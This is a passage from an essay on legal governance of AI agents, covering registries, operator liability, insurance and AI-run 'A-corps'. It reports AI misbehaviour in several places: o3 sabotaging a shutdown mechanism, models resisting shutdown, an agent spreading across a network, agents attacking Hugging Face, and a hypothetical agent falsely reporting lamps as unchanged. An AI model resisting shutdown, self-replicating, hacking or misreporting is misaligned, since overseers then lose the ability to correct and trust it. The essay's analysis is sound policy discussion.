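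Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, analyzed it. The firm's lawyers point out that the bill has no rules on when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. If a user asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, the bill doesn't settle who pays. It also wouldn't cover the lamp order, because the two firms' agents deal with each other directly rather than through a consumer platform.

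In June 2026, Estonia's government began developing a state-backed system for identifying AI agents. The head of the country's e-Residency program, which gives foreigners access to its online services, describes the proposal in TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*. A person would receive a numeric identifier, link one or more agents to it, and be liable for the agents' actions. The agents could act only within the authority that person granted them, much as an Estonian accountant can already file a client's taxes online under a limited mandate.

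The European Union's AI Act has a registration requirement, but it covers few agents. Providers of systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, must register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market, even if they have concluded that their own system isn't high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so the database may not hold much before then. China has registries for algorithms and chatbots, according to Hadfield. As of November 2026, Blycha and colleagues knew of no national digital identity system that could verify an AI agent.

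| Scheme | What goes on the register | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's public registry | Agents, each tied to an accountable party | Agents trading in a country | Proposal that needs legislation |
| Hadfield and colleagues' identifier | Agents, with an optional profile | Whoever adopts it | Proposal of August 2026 that needs no new law |
| Werbach's three tiers | Agents | Voluntary | Proposal of March 2026 |
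| Blycha and colleagues' architecture | Agents and the data they use | Agents that take consequential actions | Design of November 2026, in simulation |
| Sen. Mark Warner's bill | Companies and users that run agents | Consumers' agents on very large platforms | Introduced July 2026, then in committee |
| Estonia's system | People, with their agents linked to them | Citizens and foreign entrepreneurs | In development since June 2026 |
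| EU database | Providers and their systems | Listed high-risk uses | Enacted, with high-risk duties postponed |

Industry could start using the identifier from Hadfield and colleagues' workshop immediately, a considerable advantage over schemes that require legislation. But Hadfield notes in her proposal that a private registry can manage relations only among its members. Nothing would require a retailer to check for the identifier or a dishonest supplier to get one.

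### Records of past conduct

An identifier helps a retailer trace an agent after a bad order, and a record of the agent's behavior in earlier orders could help the retailer avoid one. The judges in the model of the Champagne fairs supplied this kind of information, and Hadfield and Koh cite Michihiro Kandori's 1992 work on the same problem. In one of Kandori's models, each trader carries a label that changes when the trader cheats, and a new partner needs to see only that label.

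The label is useful only if cheats can't change it. Suppose 100 suppliers each use an agent, and half of the agents cheat. If the records are accurate, a retailer can avoid every cheat by buying only from agents with no complaints. Now suppose 40 of the 50 cheats erase their complaints, and rivals plant false complaints against 10 of the 50 honest agents. Clean records then belong to 40 honest agents and 40 cheats, and records with complaints belong to 10 of each. Half the agents in each group are cheats, so checking the records doesn't help the retailer avoid them.

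Pei (2025) found that cooperation breaks down among long-lived traders who can manipulate their records, so it is important that agents cannot alter their own records. Blycha and colleagues want registries to be independent of every operator. In their design, both parties also submit a record of each dealing to a system that compares the two, which would reveal an alteration by one side. They acknowledge that two parties could still agree on the same false account. For example, a supplier could set up a shell company and have it falsely report a hundred excellent deliveries.

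The June draft of Warner's bill would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions for the benefit of their users. A user could ask to see the records or direct the agent to delete them, so the evidence a seller needed in a dispute with that user might no longer exist.

An agent can also escape its record by starting again under a new name. Suppose the lamp supplier's clean record is worth $8,000 in future orders, but a new agent could win the same trust for $500 in effort and lost sales. Using the hot component saves $3,000, so the supplier gains at least $2,500 by cheating and starting again. If each new registration carried over the supplier's old record, cheating would cost $8,000. The record therefore has to follow the operator, although a determined supplier could still dissolve its company and register another.

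A permanent record has drawbacks too. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract, perhaps accidentally, should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite models in which censoring or erasing records helps, for instance by keeping buyers from crowding toward a few agents with long, favorable histories. Operators also replace the AI models inside their agents, so a complaint from two years ago may concern software the agent no longer runs. The complaint would still be relevant if the supplier's instructions had caused the problem, but a retailer can't easily tell whether they did.

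### What a registry would miss

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical phone owner in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, some of which consult another company's AI service. Meanwhile, a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points. If one of these agents disrupted a neighbor's network, the neighbor would need a register that covered all of them.

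A registry that listed only the operator would lead the neighbor to someone who might be able to pay. But all the copies would share one record, so a fault in one could lead the authority to suspend them all. If the registry listed each copy separately, suspending one would achieve little, because the operator could start another. Blycha and colleagues propose recording each copy under the agent that made it, with no more authority than that agent had. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers for agents, which would have to work for those that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that exist for 20 years. No register of people or companies has had to do that. Warner's draft would require the user's express authorization before an agent passed its authority to another company's agent, but apparently not before it passed that authority to one of its own provider's copies.

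Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run an agent without telling anybody. Registration affects such an agent only when others refuse to deal with it. It does little about agents that take things without permission, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July, because the victim never agrees to a transaction in which it could ask for an identifier. Some agents may not have an operator who could register them. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four trials out of five.

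An unregistered agent might also pass as a person. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine note that Warner's bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. To keep such agents out, websites would have to make customers prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues count this friction among the drawbacks of an identity system.

A duty to check registration would reach some foreign agents, since American retailers would have to turn away any unregistered agent, wherever its operator was. But a registered foreign supplier might have no assets in the US. A retailer could serve legal papers on the supplier's local representative, win the case, and then fail to persuade a court in the supplier's country to enforce the judgment.

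Privacy conflicts with keeping records of conduct. The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing identity standards means that each counterparty sees a different one. Retailers therefore can't combine what they know about a supplier's business. They also can't warn one another about an agent, because each knows it by a different identifier. The registry could add complaints to the agent's profile, but its staff would then have to decide which complaints were fair.

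Registration would cost small operators more per order than large ones. Under Warner's draft, people who run an agent only for themselves count as providers and have to register before the agent can use a large platform's interface. If registering and keeping records cost $500 a year, a firm with 10,000 orders a year would pay 5 cents an order, and a person who places ten would pay $50 an order. Letting providers attest to their own compliance keeps the cost down, but a retailer that checks a self-attested entry learns only what the provider has claimed.

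### What registration asks of the agent

An AI agent needs almost no abilities of its own to be on a register. It has to carry an identifier and present it on request, and the operator's other software could do that for it. A car doesn't need to understand traffic law to have a number plate. An agent could be registered even if it can't read norms, or if it reads them well but ignores them whenever it expects to escape a penalty.

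Legislators can attach more demanding conditions. Sen. Mark Warner's draft places duties on the agents themselves as well as on their providers. An agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and respect its user's reasonable expectations, and the user could not waive these duties. Nobody writes down all of their expectations, so an agent would need considerable normative competence to meet this standard, at least toward its own user. The draft would do less for the people on the other side of the transaction.

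Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the conditions for such duties exist yet. Agents would have to be able to identify a particular consumer's interests, and verifying that an agent has stayed faithful to those interests is a very hard technical problem. Providers could still register by declaring that their agents comply. Hadfield also expects governments to set rules for how developers train agents, and to revoke the registration of agents that don't meet them. Those rules could require agents to pass a test of normative competence, if someone devised one that predicted how agents behave in real trades.

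In the lamp case, a working registry would let the retailer trace the agent's identifier to the supplier, deliver the legal papers and show that the agent had authority to sell lamps at $20 each. The judge would still have to decide whether the contract ruled out a component that neither firm had mentioned, based on the order, trade customs and what the two firms would probably have agreed.

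## Making operators liable for their agents

If the judge decides that the contract ruled out the hot component, the supplier is in breach even if nobody at the firm chose it, because the supplier promised the lamps. The defense that no person made the choice is stronger when the agents also wrote the contract, or when an agent harms someone who never dealt with its operator. Employers have long raised similar defenses about their employees, and most proposals on AI agents start from the rules courts developed in response.

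### What employers answer for

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf. If the supplier's van driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to the retailer, the cyclist can sue the supplier, even if it hired a driver with a perfect record and trained him well. She needs to prove only that the driver was careless on the job.

The rule mostly covers employees, because an employer has the right to control how they work. The employer is liable even if it never uses that right. If the supplier had hired an independent courier that chose its own drivers and routes, the cyclist would usually have to sue the courier instead.

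The wrong must also fall within the scope of employment. A driver who stops for lunch on his route is still within it, but one who takes the van to visit a friend 100 miles away is outside it, on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". Disobedience alone doesn't take an employee outside the scope. If the supplier forbids speeding and the driver speeds to deliver the lamps on time, the supplier still pays.

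Whether a contract made by an agent binds the principal depends on the agent's authority. Human agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe their principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. They have apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that they may act for the principal. If a supplier privately forbids its sales manager to give discounts above 5%, a retailer that accepts 10% from her in good faith can still hold the supplier to that discount.

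These rules fit software awkwardly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not a legal agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, concludes that a company can't claim its software went off on a frolic, because legally the company was only using a tool. That seems right for contracts, but for accidents the classification may help the company. The cyclist wins by showing that the driver was careless, but if a tool can't be careless, someone injured by an AI agent may have to show that the operator was careless in choosing or supervising it, which is harder.

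Actual authority also requires an agent that can form reasonable beliefs about what its principal wants. The supplier told its agent to fill the order at the lowest cost, and a human manager would have understood that this didn't permit hotter lamps. The worse an agent is at interpreting such instructions, the more of its acts fall outside its actual authority, and the more outsiders depend on apparent authority or a statute.

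### Contracts that no person has read

Suppose the retailer's agent accepted a clause that limits the supplier's liability to $500, and nobody at the retailer ever read it. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely settles whether the retailer has agreed. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* counts 49 states that have adopted this model law. Under Section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people programmed and used the machine. The federal E-SIGN Act contains a similar rule. The clause therefore binds the retailer unless another rule of contract law invalidates it.

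James Toomey, who teaches contracts at the University of Iowa, doubts that such agreements should bind anyone. In his article, *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. Under the objective theory, the two models have a contract, because a contract depends on how a reasonable person would understand the parties' words, whatever they privately meant.

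Toomey thinks the test must therefore be wrong. The models' words may be as meaningless as a sentence that clouds happened to form, because nobody was trying to communicate. The usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, also concern beings with minds. He prefers to see the objective theory as a rule of evidence, under which courts go by the parties' words because they can't trust what someone later claims to have meant.

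Hoffman accepts most of this as theory but finds the example too easy, because no person had a stake in what the two models wrote. Toomey would enforce a deal in which two people agree beforehand to accept a model's output. Hoffman expects disputes to fall between these cases, when a firm has authorized an agent to buy things and never hears about the particular purchase. Section 14 attributes that purchase to the firm whether or not the agent has a mind. Hoffman adds that the seller who shipped the goods relied on the deal, and that firms would deploy agents more aggressively if they could disown bad bargains.

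He and Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association imagine a firm whose purchasing agent makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that makes the firm cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff receive the goods and pay the invoices. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act adopts the act, including terms the principal never saw. The firm will argue that it didn't know, and the suppliers will reply that it deliberately avoided finding out.

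The statutes give courts a workable way to decide who is bound, and Hoffman argues persuasively that judges won't abandon it over a philosophical objection. The statutes help less in deciding what the contract means. When two agents have negotiated an order that doesn't mention components, the court has to infer what the two firms wanted from their instructions, their past dealings and the customs of the trade, even though neither firm ever considered the order. As Toomey points out, an agent's words may be poor evidence of what its operator wanted. Hoffman and McCormack also expect disputes over which document is the contract when the published terms, the negotiated changes and the agents' logs differ.

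### When an agent harms a stranger

Suppose the supplier's agent, looking for new customers, checks the prices on a small shop's website thousands of times an hour until the site fails. The shop has no contract with the supplier and must rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary on Mondaq, the statute doesn't create strict liability, and defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

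The supplier therefore can't defend itself in a California court merely by saying that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable supplier would have foreseen the flood of requests. The two arguments overlap, because an agent's autonomy is much of what makes its conduct hard to foresee. The effect of AB 316 will depend on how readily courts accept the argument about foreseeability.

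Courts have decided few relevant cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's published policy ruled out. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what was on its website. The decision concerned a misleading statement to a consumer and doesn't bind American courts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed without deciding whether the company was at fault. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring tools was the employer's agent. Under that theory the agent is the vendor, which can be sued, so the court didn't have to decide the software's legal status.

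Two pending suits against OpenAI bear more directly on operator liability, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued over the agents' attacks under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit, pointing to its technical report on the attacks and a model it held back.

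### Hacking without intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentional* access to a computer without authorization. An operator that didn't know its agent was breaking in didn't intend the break-in, and the agent probably didn't intend it either in the sense the law requires. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He wanted Congress to impose strict liability on AI developers.

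Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower remedy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face both civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop operators or developers.

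Recklessness usually means recognizing a serious risk and ignoring it. If the test applies to the agent rather than its operator, a prosecutor has to show that the software recognized the risk, and an operator could escape liability because its agent couldn't. Hawley's own description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, avoids this problem by making users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court would then look at what the operator knew about its agent, and knowingly choosing one that couldn't recognize a break-in would count against the operator.

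The bill was still a proposal on November 18, when the law firm Crowell & Moring listed it in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The list also includes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let victims sue AI companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

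### Developers, operators and the fine print

The European Union relies more on holding manufacturers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not fault, and a court may presume the defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A family whose curtains caught fire could claim from the lamp's manufacturer, whether a person or an AI agent had chosen the component. The directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for business, so the retailer couldn't claim under it for damage to its shop shelves.

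Developers and operators can also shift losses between themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright describes updated commercial terms from one of the biggest AI providers that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause doesn't bind the shop whose website failed, because the shop never agreed to it. But if the supplier compensates the shop because the supplier's agent couldn't judge how much traffic a small site tolerates, the clause prevents the supplier from recovering that money from the developer.

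This arrangement needn't make agents any worse if buyers can tell which models read norms well. Operators that bear the losses should then pay more for models that cause fewer of them, and developers should compete to supply those models. But a lamp supplier can hardly test this for itself, and it would learn little about its own trade from a benchmark about which door to leave a café by. The developer can judge much better, because it sees the model fail for thousands of customers. A clause that puts the whole loss on the operator therefore takes it off the developer, which could most easily reduce it.

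### A phantom and four animals

The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, argue that courts can assign responsibility without deciding whether a machine has a mind. They call an AI system a "phantom agent" because it affects people's legal rights but bears no responsibility itself. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, and then hold its developer, operator or user responsible.

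Gervais and Nay would consider how far the agent went beyond what a person had directed, whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting was. Suppose the supplier's agent fits the hot component after a failed heat test and then reports the lamps as unchanged, and the retailer alleges fraud. The agent's persistence would favor treating the false report as intentional. The retailer would have a much weaker case if the agent had never noticed the heat. No court has yet adopted these factors as a test, but under them an operator may face more serious charges when its agent is competent and dishonest than when it is merely ignorant.

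Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have borrowed from medieval English law on animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot that gave businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
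| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps rank patients in an emergency room | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

When AI agents are classed by analogy with animals, owners are liable for "Pomeranians" and "pit bulls", and pit bulls also need closer regulation. Regulators would mostly tolerate "foxes" and keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock wants wolves to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions, much as a registry would.

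The lamp supplier's agent counts as a Pomeranian under the scheme, which correctly sends the retailer to the supplier. The scheme is less useful for predicting how the agent will behave toward other people. The Harvard group calls a system domesticated if it responds well to the person or company using it. A dog that bites on command is domesticated in that sense, and so is an agent that conceals a hot component because its operator wants cheap lamps.

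### What a liable operator will pay for

An operator that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to buy an agent that makes fewer of them. Suppose that for $2,000 a year the supplier can have a more competent agent, which cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 harm from 5% to 1%. The supplier's expected payments fall by 4% of $100,000, or $4,000, so it buys the better agent. In general, an operator buys competence that costs c if

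(x − y) × min(H, A) ≥ c,

where x and y are the chances of harm without and with the competence, H is the size of the harm, and A is the most the operator can lose. An operator with only $30,000 to lose saves just $1,200 and keeps the worse agent. It would need at least $50,000 at stake before the purchase paid.

The example assumes that victims always prove their cases. If they succeed only 40% of the time, a wealthy operator's expected saving falls from $4,000 to $1,600, so that operator doesn't buy competence either.

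A wealthy operator may also find a cheaper way to be safe. Suppose it could cut the chance of harm to 1% by restricting its agent to a fixed list of parts and customers. If the restriction costs $500 a year, including the value of the harmless improvements it prevents, the operator will choose it. If it would prevent $3,000 worth of harmless improvements, the operator will choose competence instead. Liability should therefore produce restricted agents for routine work and more competent ones for open-ended work, which is sensible.

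Liability is a much weaker incentive to buy an honest agent. The operator pays only for harm that someone traces to it, so an agent that hides harm also saves it money. The competent agent's operator expects to pay $1,000 a year. If another agent costs the same, leaves the chance of harm at 5%, and hides harm so well that victims prove only one case in ten, its operator expects to pay $500. Most firms wouldn't order such an agent, but a firm that compared agents by last year's claims could select one without realizing it. A court that found concealment would have to more than double the damages to make the honest agent cheaper. Legislators could also require operators to keep logs that the agent can't alter, and let courts presume that any missing logs would have counted against the operator.

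### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is a common remedy when operators couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the operator with $30,000 must insure against the full $100,000. An insurer that breaks even charges $5,000 a year for the ordinary agent and $1,000 for the competent one. The operator now spends $2,000 on competence because doing so saves $4,000 in premiums.

Premium discounts can encourage operators to buy competent agents only if the insurer can tell them from ordinary ones, but an imperfect test may be enough. Suppose competent agents pass a test 90% of the time and ordinary ones 30%, and passing takes $4,000 off the premium. Competence then raises the expected discount from $1,200 to $3,600, a gain of $2,400, which would justify paying $2,000 for it. If ordinary agents passed half the time, the gain would be only $1,600 and operators wouldn't buy competence at that price.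 The insurer therefore needs the same kind of test as a registry that required competence for entry, and developers would have an incentive to train agents to pass whatever test it used.

Insurance also drives some operators out. An operator that earns $2,500 a year from its agent would give it up, because competence and the premium together cost $3,000. Society is better off without an agent that costs more than it earns. But an insurer with no history of claims might protect itself by charging $4,000 to insure even a competent agent. An operator that earned $5,000 a year would then drop out too, although its agent was worth having.

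Insurers also count on most customers having no claim in a given year. If 1,000 operators use copies of one agent and each pays a $1,000 premium, the insurer collects $1 million, but the copies could all make the same misjudgment and bring claims of $100 million. Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds, or shared liability for autonomous agents that nobody can trace to a person. These would compensate victims, but they wouldn't encourage operators to choose better agents unless riskier operators contributed more.

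### Acts that nobody foresaw or authorized

The operators in these examples pay for every harm that someone can prove. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or control. Even strict product liability has exceptions, such as when a consumer uses a product in an unforeseeable way. Human principals, too, are liable only for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction as general as making $1 million hardly defines the limits of that authority, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will have reliable technical ways to limit what their agents do. They think AI agents will probably need new rules of liability and agency.

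Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle to liability than it looks. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July, the operator of a very capable agent could hardly claim that hacking was unforeseeable.

Control is the harder problem for operator liability. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, as Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If the law excused operators for agents' acts they couldn't control, it would favor those that kept the least control.

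Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, avoid this by attaching legal duties to the decision to delegate. An organization that lets an agent act without prior human review would have to limit the agent's authority in advance. Human review would count only if the reviewer had the information, authority and time to stop an action. The supplier couldn't use its ignorance of what the agent was doing as a defense, because its own choices had caused that ignorance.

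Liability for truly unforeseeable harm can't lead operators to take precautions, since nobody knows which ones to take. It can still affect whether operators use agents. If an agent causes unforeseeable harm of $1,000 a year on average, a strictly liable operator will stop using it unless it earns more than that. If the law excused the harm, operators would keep using some agents that cost other people more than the agents earned.

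### Agents that hire other agents

Suppose the supplier's agent asks a second firm's agent to find retailers who might become customers, and that agent hires a third firm's agent to collect prices from the retailers' websites. The third agent overwhelms a small shop's site in the busiest week of the year, at a cost of $100,000. The second agent may have told the third that the shops had consented, and Artzt and deVadoss warn that agents further down a chain can treat an earlier mistake as fact. Nobody at any of the three firms chose this combination of agents.

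Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that existing doctrines handle such chains badly. Product liability rules for component makers assume that someone selected the components in advance. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorized the work, but the supplier may not know that the third agent exists. Courts can divide a loss among wrongdoers only with evidence of what each contributed, and agents seldom log what they tell one another. AB 316 forbids defendants to blame the autonomy of an AI system, but it doesn't settle which of three companies pays. Hoffman counts up to seven kinds of firm that could end up in court over one failed purchase, including the buyer, the supplier, the model's provider and the payment processor.

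Dividing the loss weakens each firm's reason to take care, even when the evidence is good. If the court splits the shop's $100,000 loss equally among the three firms, the supplier's share is about $33,000. Spending $2,000 to cut the chance of harm from 5% to 1% then saves the supplier only about $1,300 on average, so it doesn't spend the money, although doing so would save the three firms $4,000 together. The other two firms may reason the same way. If the supplier had to pay the shop in full and then recover whatever it could prove the others owed, it would have a stronger reason to take care.

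Srinivasan proposes that agents log every handoff, that each agent have a verifiable identity linking it to its developer, and that legislators state how firms share the loss. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. In the shop's case, the supplier, as operator, seems a better choice because it set the task and could have limited which agents its own agent might hire, while the developer may have known nothing about the supplier's search for customers. The presumption would suit a developer that runs the whole service and picks the other agents itself.

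### Where the demand for competence ends up

Holding the operator liable can largely replace holding the agent to account if the operator is identifiable and solvent and the harm comes to light. A supplier whose agent harms a retailer, for example, can pay the retailer and change the agent's instructions.

Somebody at the supplier still has to work out what to change. The judgment will concern one component, and a manager who reads it narrowly will ban that component but leave the agent free to choose another that runs just as hot. A manager who knows the trade will see that the retailer objected to the heat, and will guess that it would also object to a flimsy plug. Operator liability shifts the need for normative competence from the agent to whoever builds, chooses and instructs it. As firms replace such managers with agents, they will need agents that have this knowledge, or will have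 to restrict them to work that doesn't require it.

Making operators liable also requires an operator. If an agent supports itself and no one can trace it to an owner, nobody pays for its competence. Weinstock would turn to corporate law for such agents.

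## Making AI agents answer for their own acts

Corporate law already lets people sue defendants that have no body or mind. If a lamp company breaks a contract, the retailer can sue the company by name, and a court can seize the money in its bank account even if everyone who handled the order has left. Hadfield and Koh describe how AI agents could acquire a similar status. An agent would sue and be sued in its own name, and it would need assets that it owns and controls and that a court can seize.

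The retailer couldn't collect a judgment from an agent that owned nothing or kept its money in a digital wallet no court could open. If someone else controlled the money, losing it would give the agent no reason to act differently on the next order.

The analogy between AI agents and corporations has a weak point, because people run corporations. Blycha and colleagues note that corporate responsibility can always be traced to identifiable people. Australian law, for example, counts anyone who takes part in a corporation's decisions as an officer. If an AI agent made the decisions, something else would have to make the company obey the law.

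### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, tries to give that reason. It first distinguishes two ways to identify an agent. Thin identity links each act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity singles out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalize the agent itself.

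Most registries are meant to establish only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues think that isn't enough. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. A court may hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it. But a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would be absurd, because the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the murder without effort. The operator of an AI agent is often in Wal-Mart's position. The agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions, its user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and no human controls all of these. An operator that checked every decision would lose the benefit of having an agent.

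A penalty also has to punish the right agent. Suppose people blame Anna for everything her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Now suppose the twins have the same goals, and each is content as long as either is free to pursue them. Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and transfer her own money to Betty before a court can take it. The law must treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

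### Why agents are hard to count

Suppose the supplier's agent starts 17 copies of itself to fill the lamp order. One copy finds the hot component, another approves it, and all of them stop running when the lamps ship. The copies have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They behave like one agent if they share the goal of making the order succeed, but like 17 agents if each copy's goal is only to finish its own part.

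Two copies of a model with the same weights may still be different agents, because prompts also shape goals. If a user tells one copy to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, the two might compromise or compete. Models from different companies can also work together so closely that they act as a unit. Over a year, an operator may replace an agent's model, prompt and memory one at a time, with no moment when the old agent ended and a new one began. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights to determine what counts as one agent, and two copies that behave alike may be pursuing different goals.

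There is some evidence that models differ in what they treat as themselves. In an experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies, though a model might react to such wording without any stable view of what it is.

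### How an A-corp would work

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", instead of trying to settle how many agents there are. Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Whoever formed one would have to disclose its owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

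The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces signatures other computers can check. With the key, the manager could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue tokens that grant narrower powers. One copy of the supplier's agent might get a token for comparing component prices, and another might get one for spending up to $100. The manager could revoke either token at any time.

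A national registry would store the public code that matches each company's key and could list what each token permits. The retailer's software would check a signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, as web browsers do when they verify a site. A purchase beyond a token's limit would fail.

Any act signed with a valid key or token would count as the company's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of his job, but an A-corp could not blame a rogue copy, because the law would not treat any copy as separate from the company. Arbel and colleagues think lawmakers should eventually require agents to present these credentials when they act in public, and require businesses to check them. Voluntary use wouldn't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

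In the lamp case, the signatures would show which copy bought the hot component and which company must answer for it. But cheap parts would fall well within a spending limit, so the token would allow the purchase, and the dispute over what the contract implied would remain.

### Whether stable agents would emerge

The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would turn into thickly identified agents without anyone having to look inside them. It rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goal, an agent needs money and, above all, computing power, without which it can't run. If the A-corp owns those resources, the manager has a strong reason to guard them. It will give broad powers only to AI systems that it is confident share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest. The Istanbul copy might let the Copenhagen copy look up car services to the airport but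 not buy the tickets. This resembles an ordinary firm, whose founders pick partners they trust and let a stock clerk handle only stock.

Managers will sometimes misjudge a system and give full powers to one with rival goals. The parts pursuing each goal will then rush to spend the money before the others do, and the company will run out of computing power and fail. This selects for A-corps that happen to act coherently.

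This is a clever way around the counting problem, and the comparison with firms makes it plausible. But selection favors companies that stay solvent, including those that break rules without getting caught. The argument doesn't distinguish an A-corp that ships cool lamps from one that ships substandard lamps to customers it has learned will never open them.

Selection also leaves victims with losses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 A-corps misread an unwritten duty, and each does $100,000 of damage but has only $40,000 to pay for it. Selection removes all 200, but their victims never recover the remaining $12 million.

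Copies of the same model raise another version of the twins case. Arbel and colleagues write that their scheme can govern agents that care about their copies, as long as the copies belong to the same A-corp. But thousands of owners may use the same model. If its copies all pursue the same outcome, regardless of which of them achieves it, a court that bankrupts one A-corp leaves the others free to carry on. The law can reverse transfers made to dodge a judgment, but that doesn't stop the other copies from pursuing the shared goal.

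### What the scheme requires of the agent

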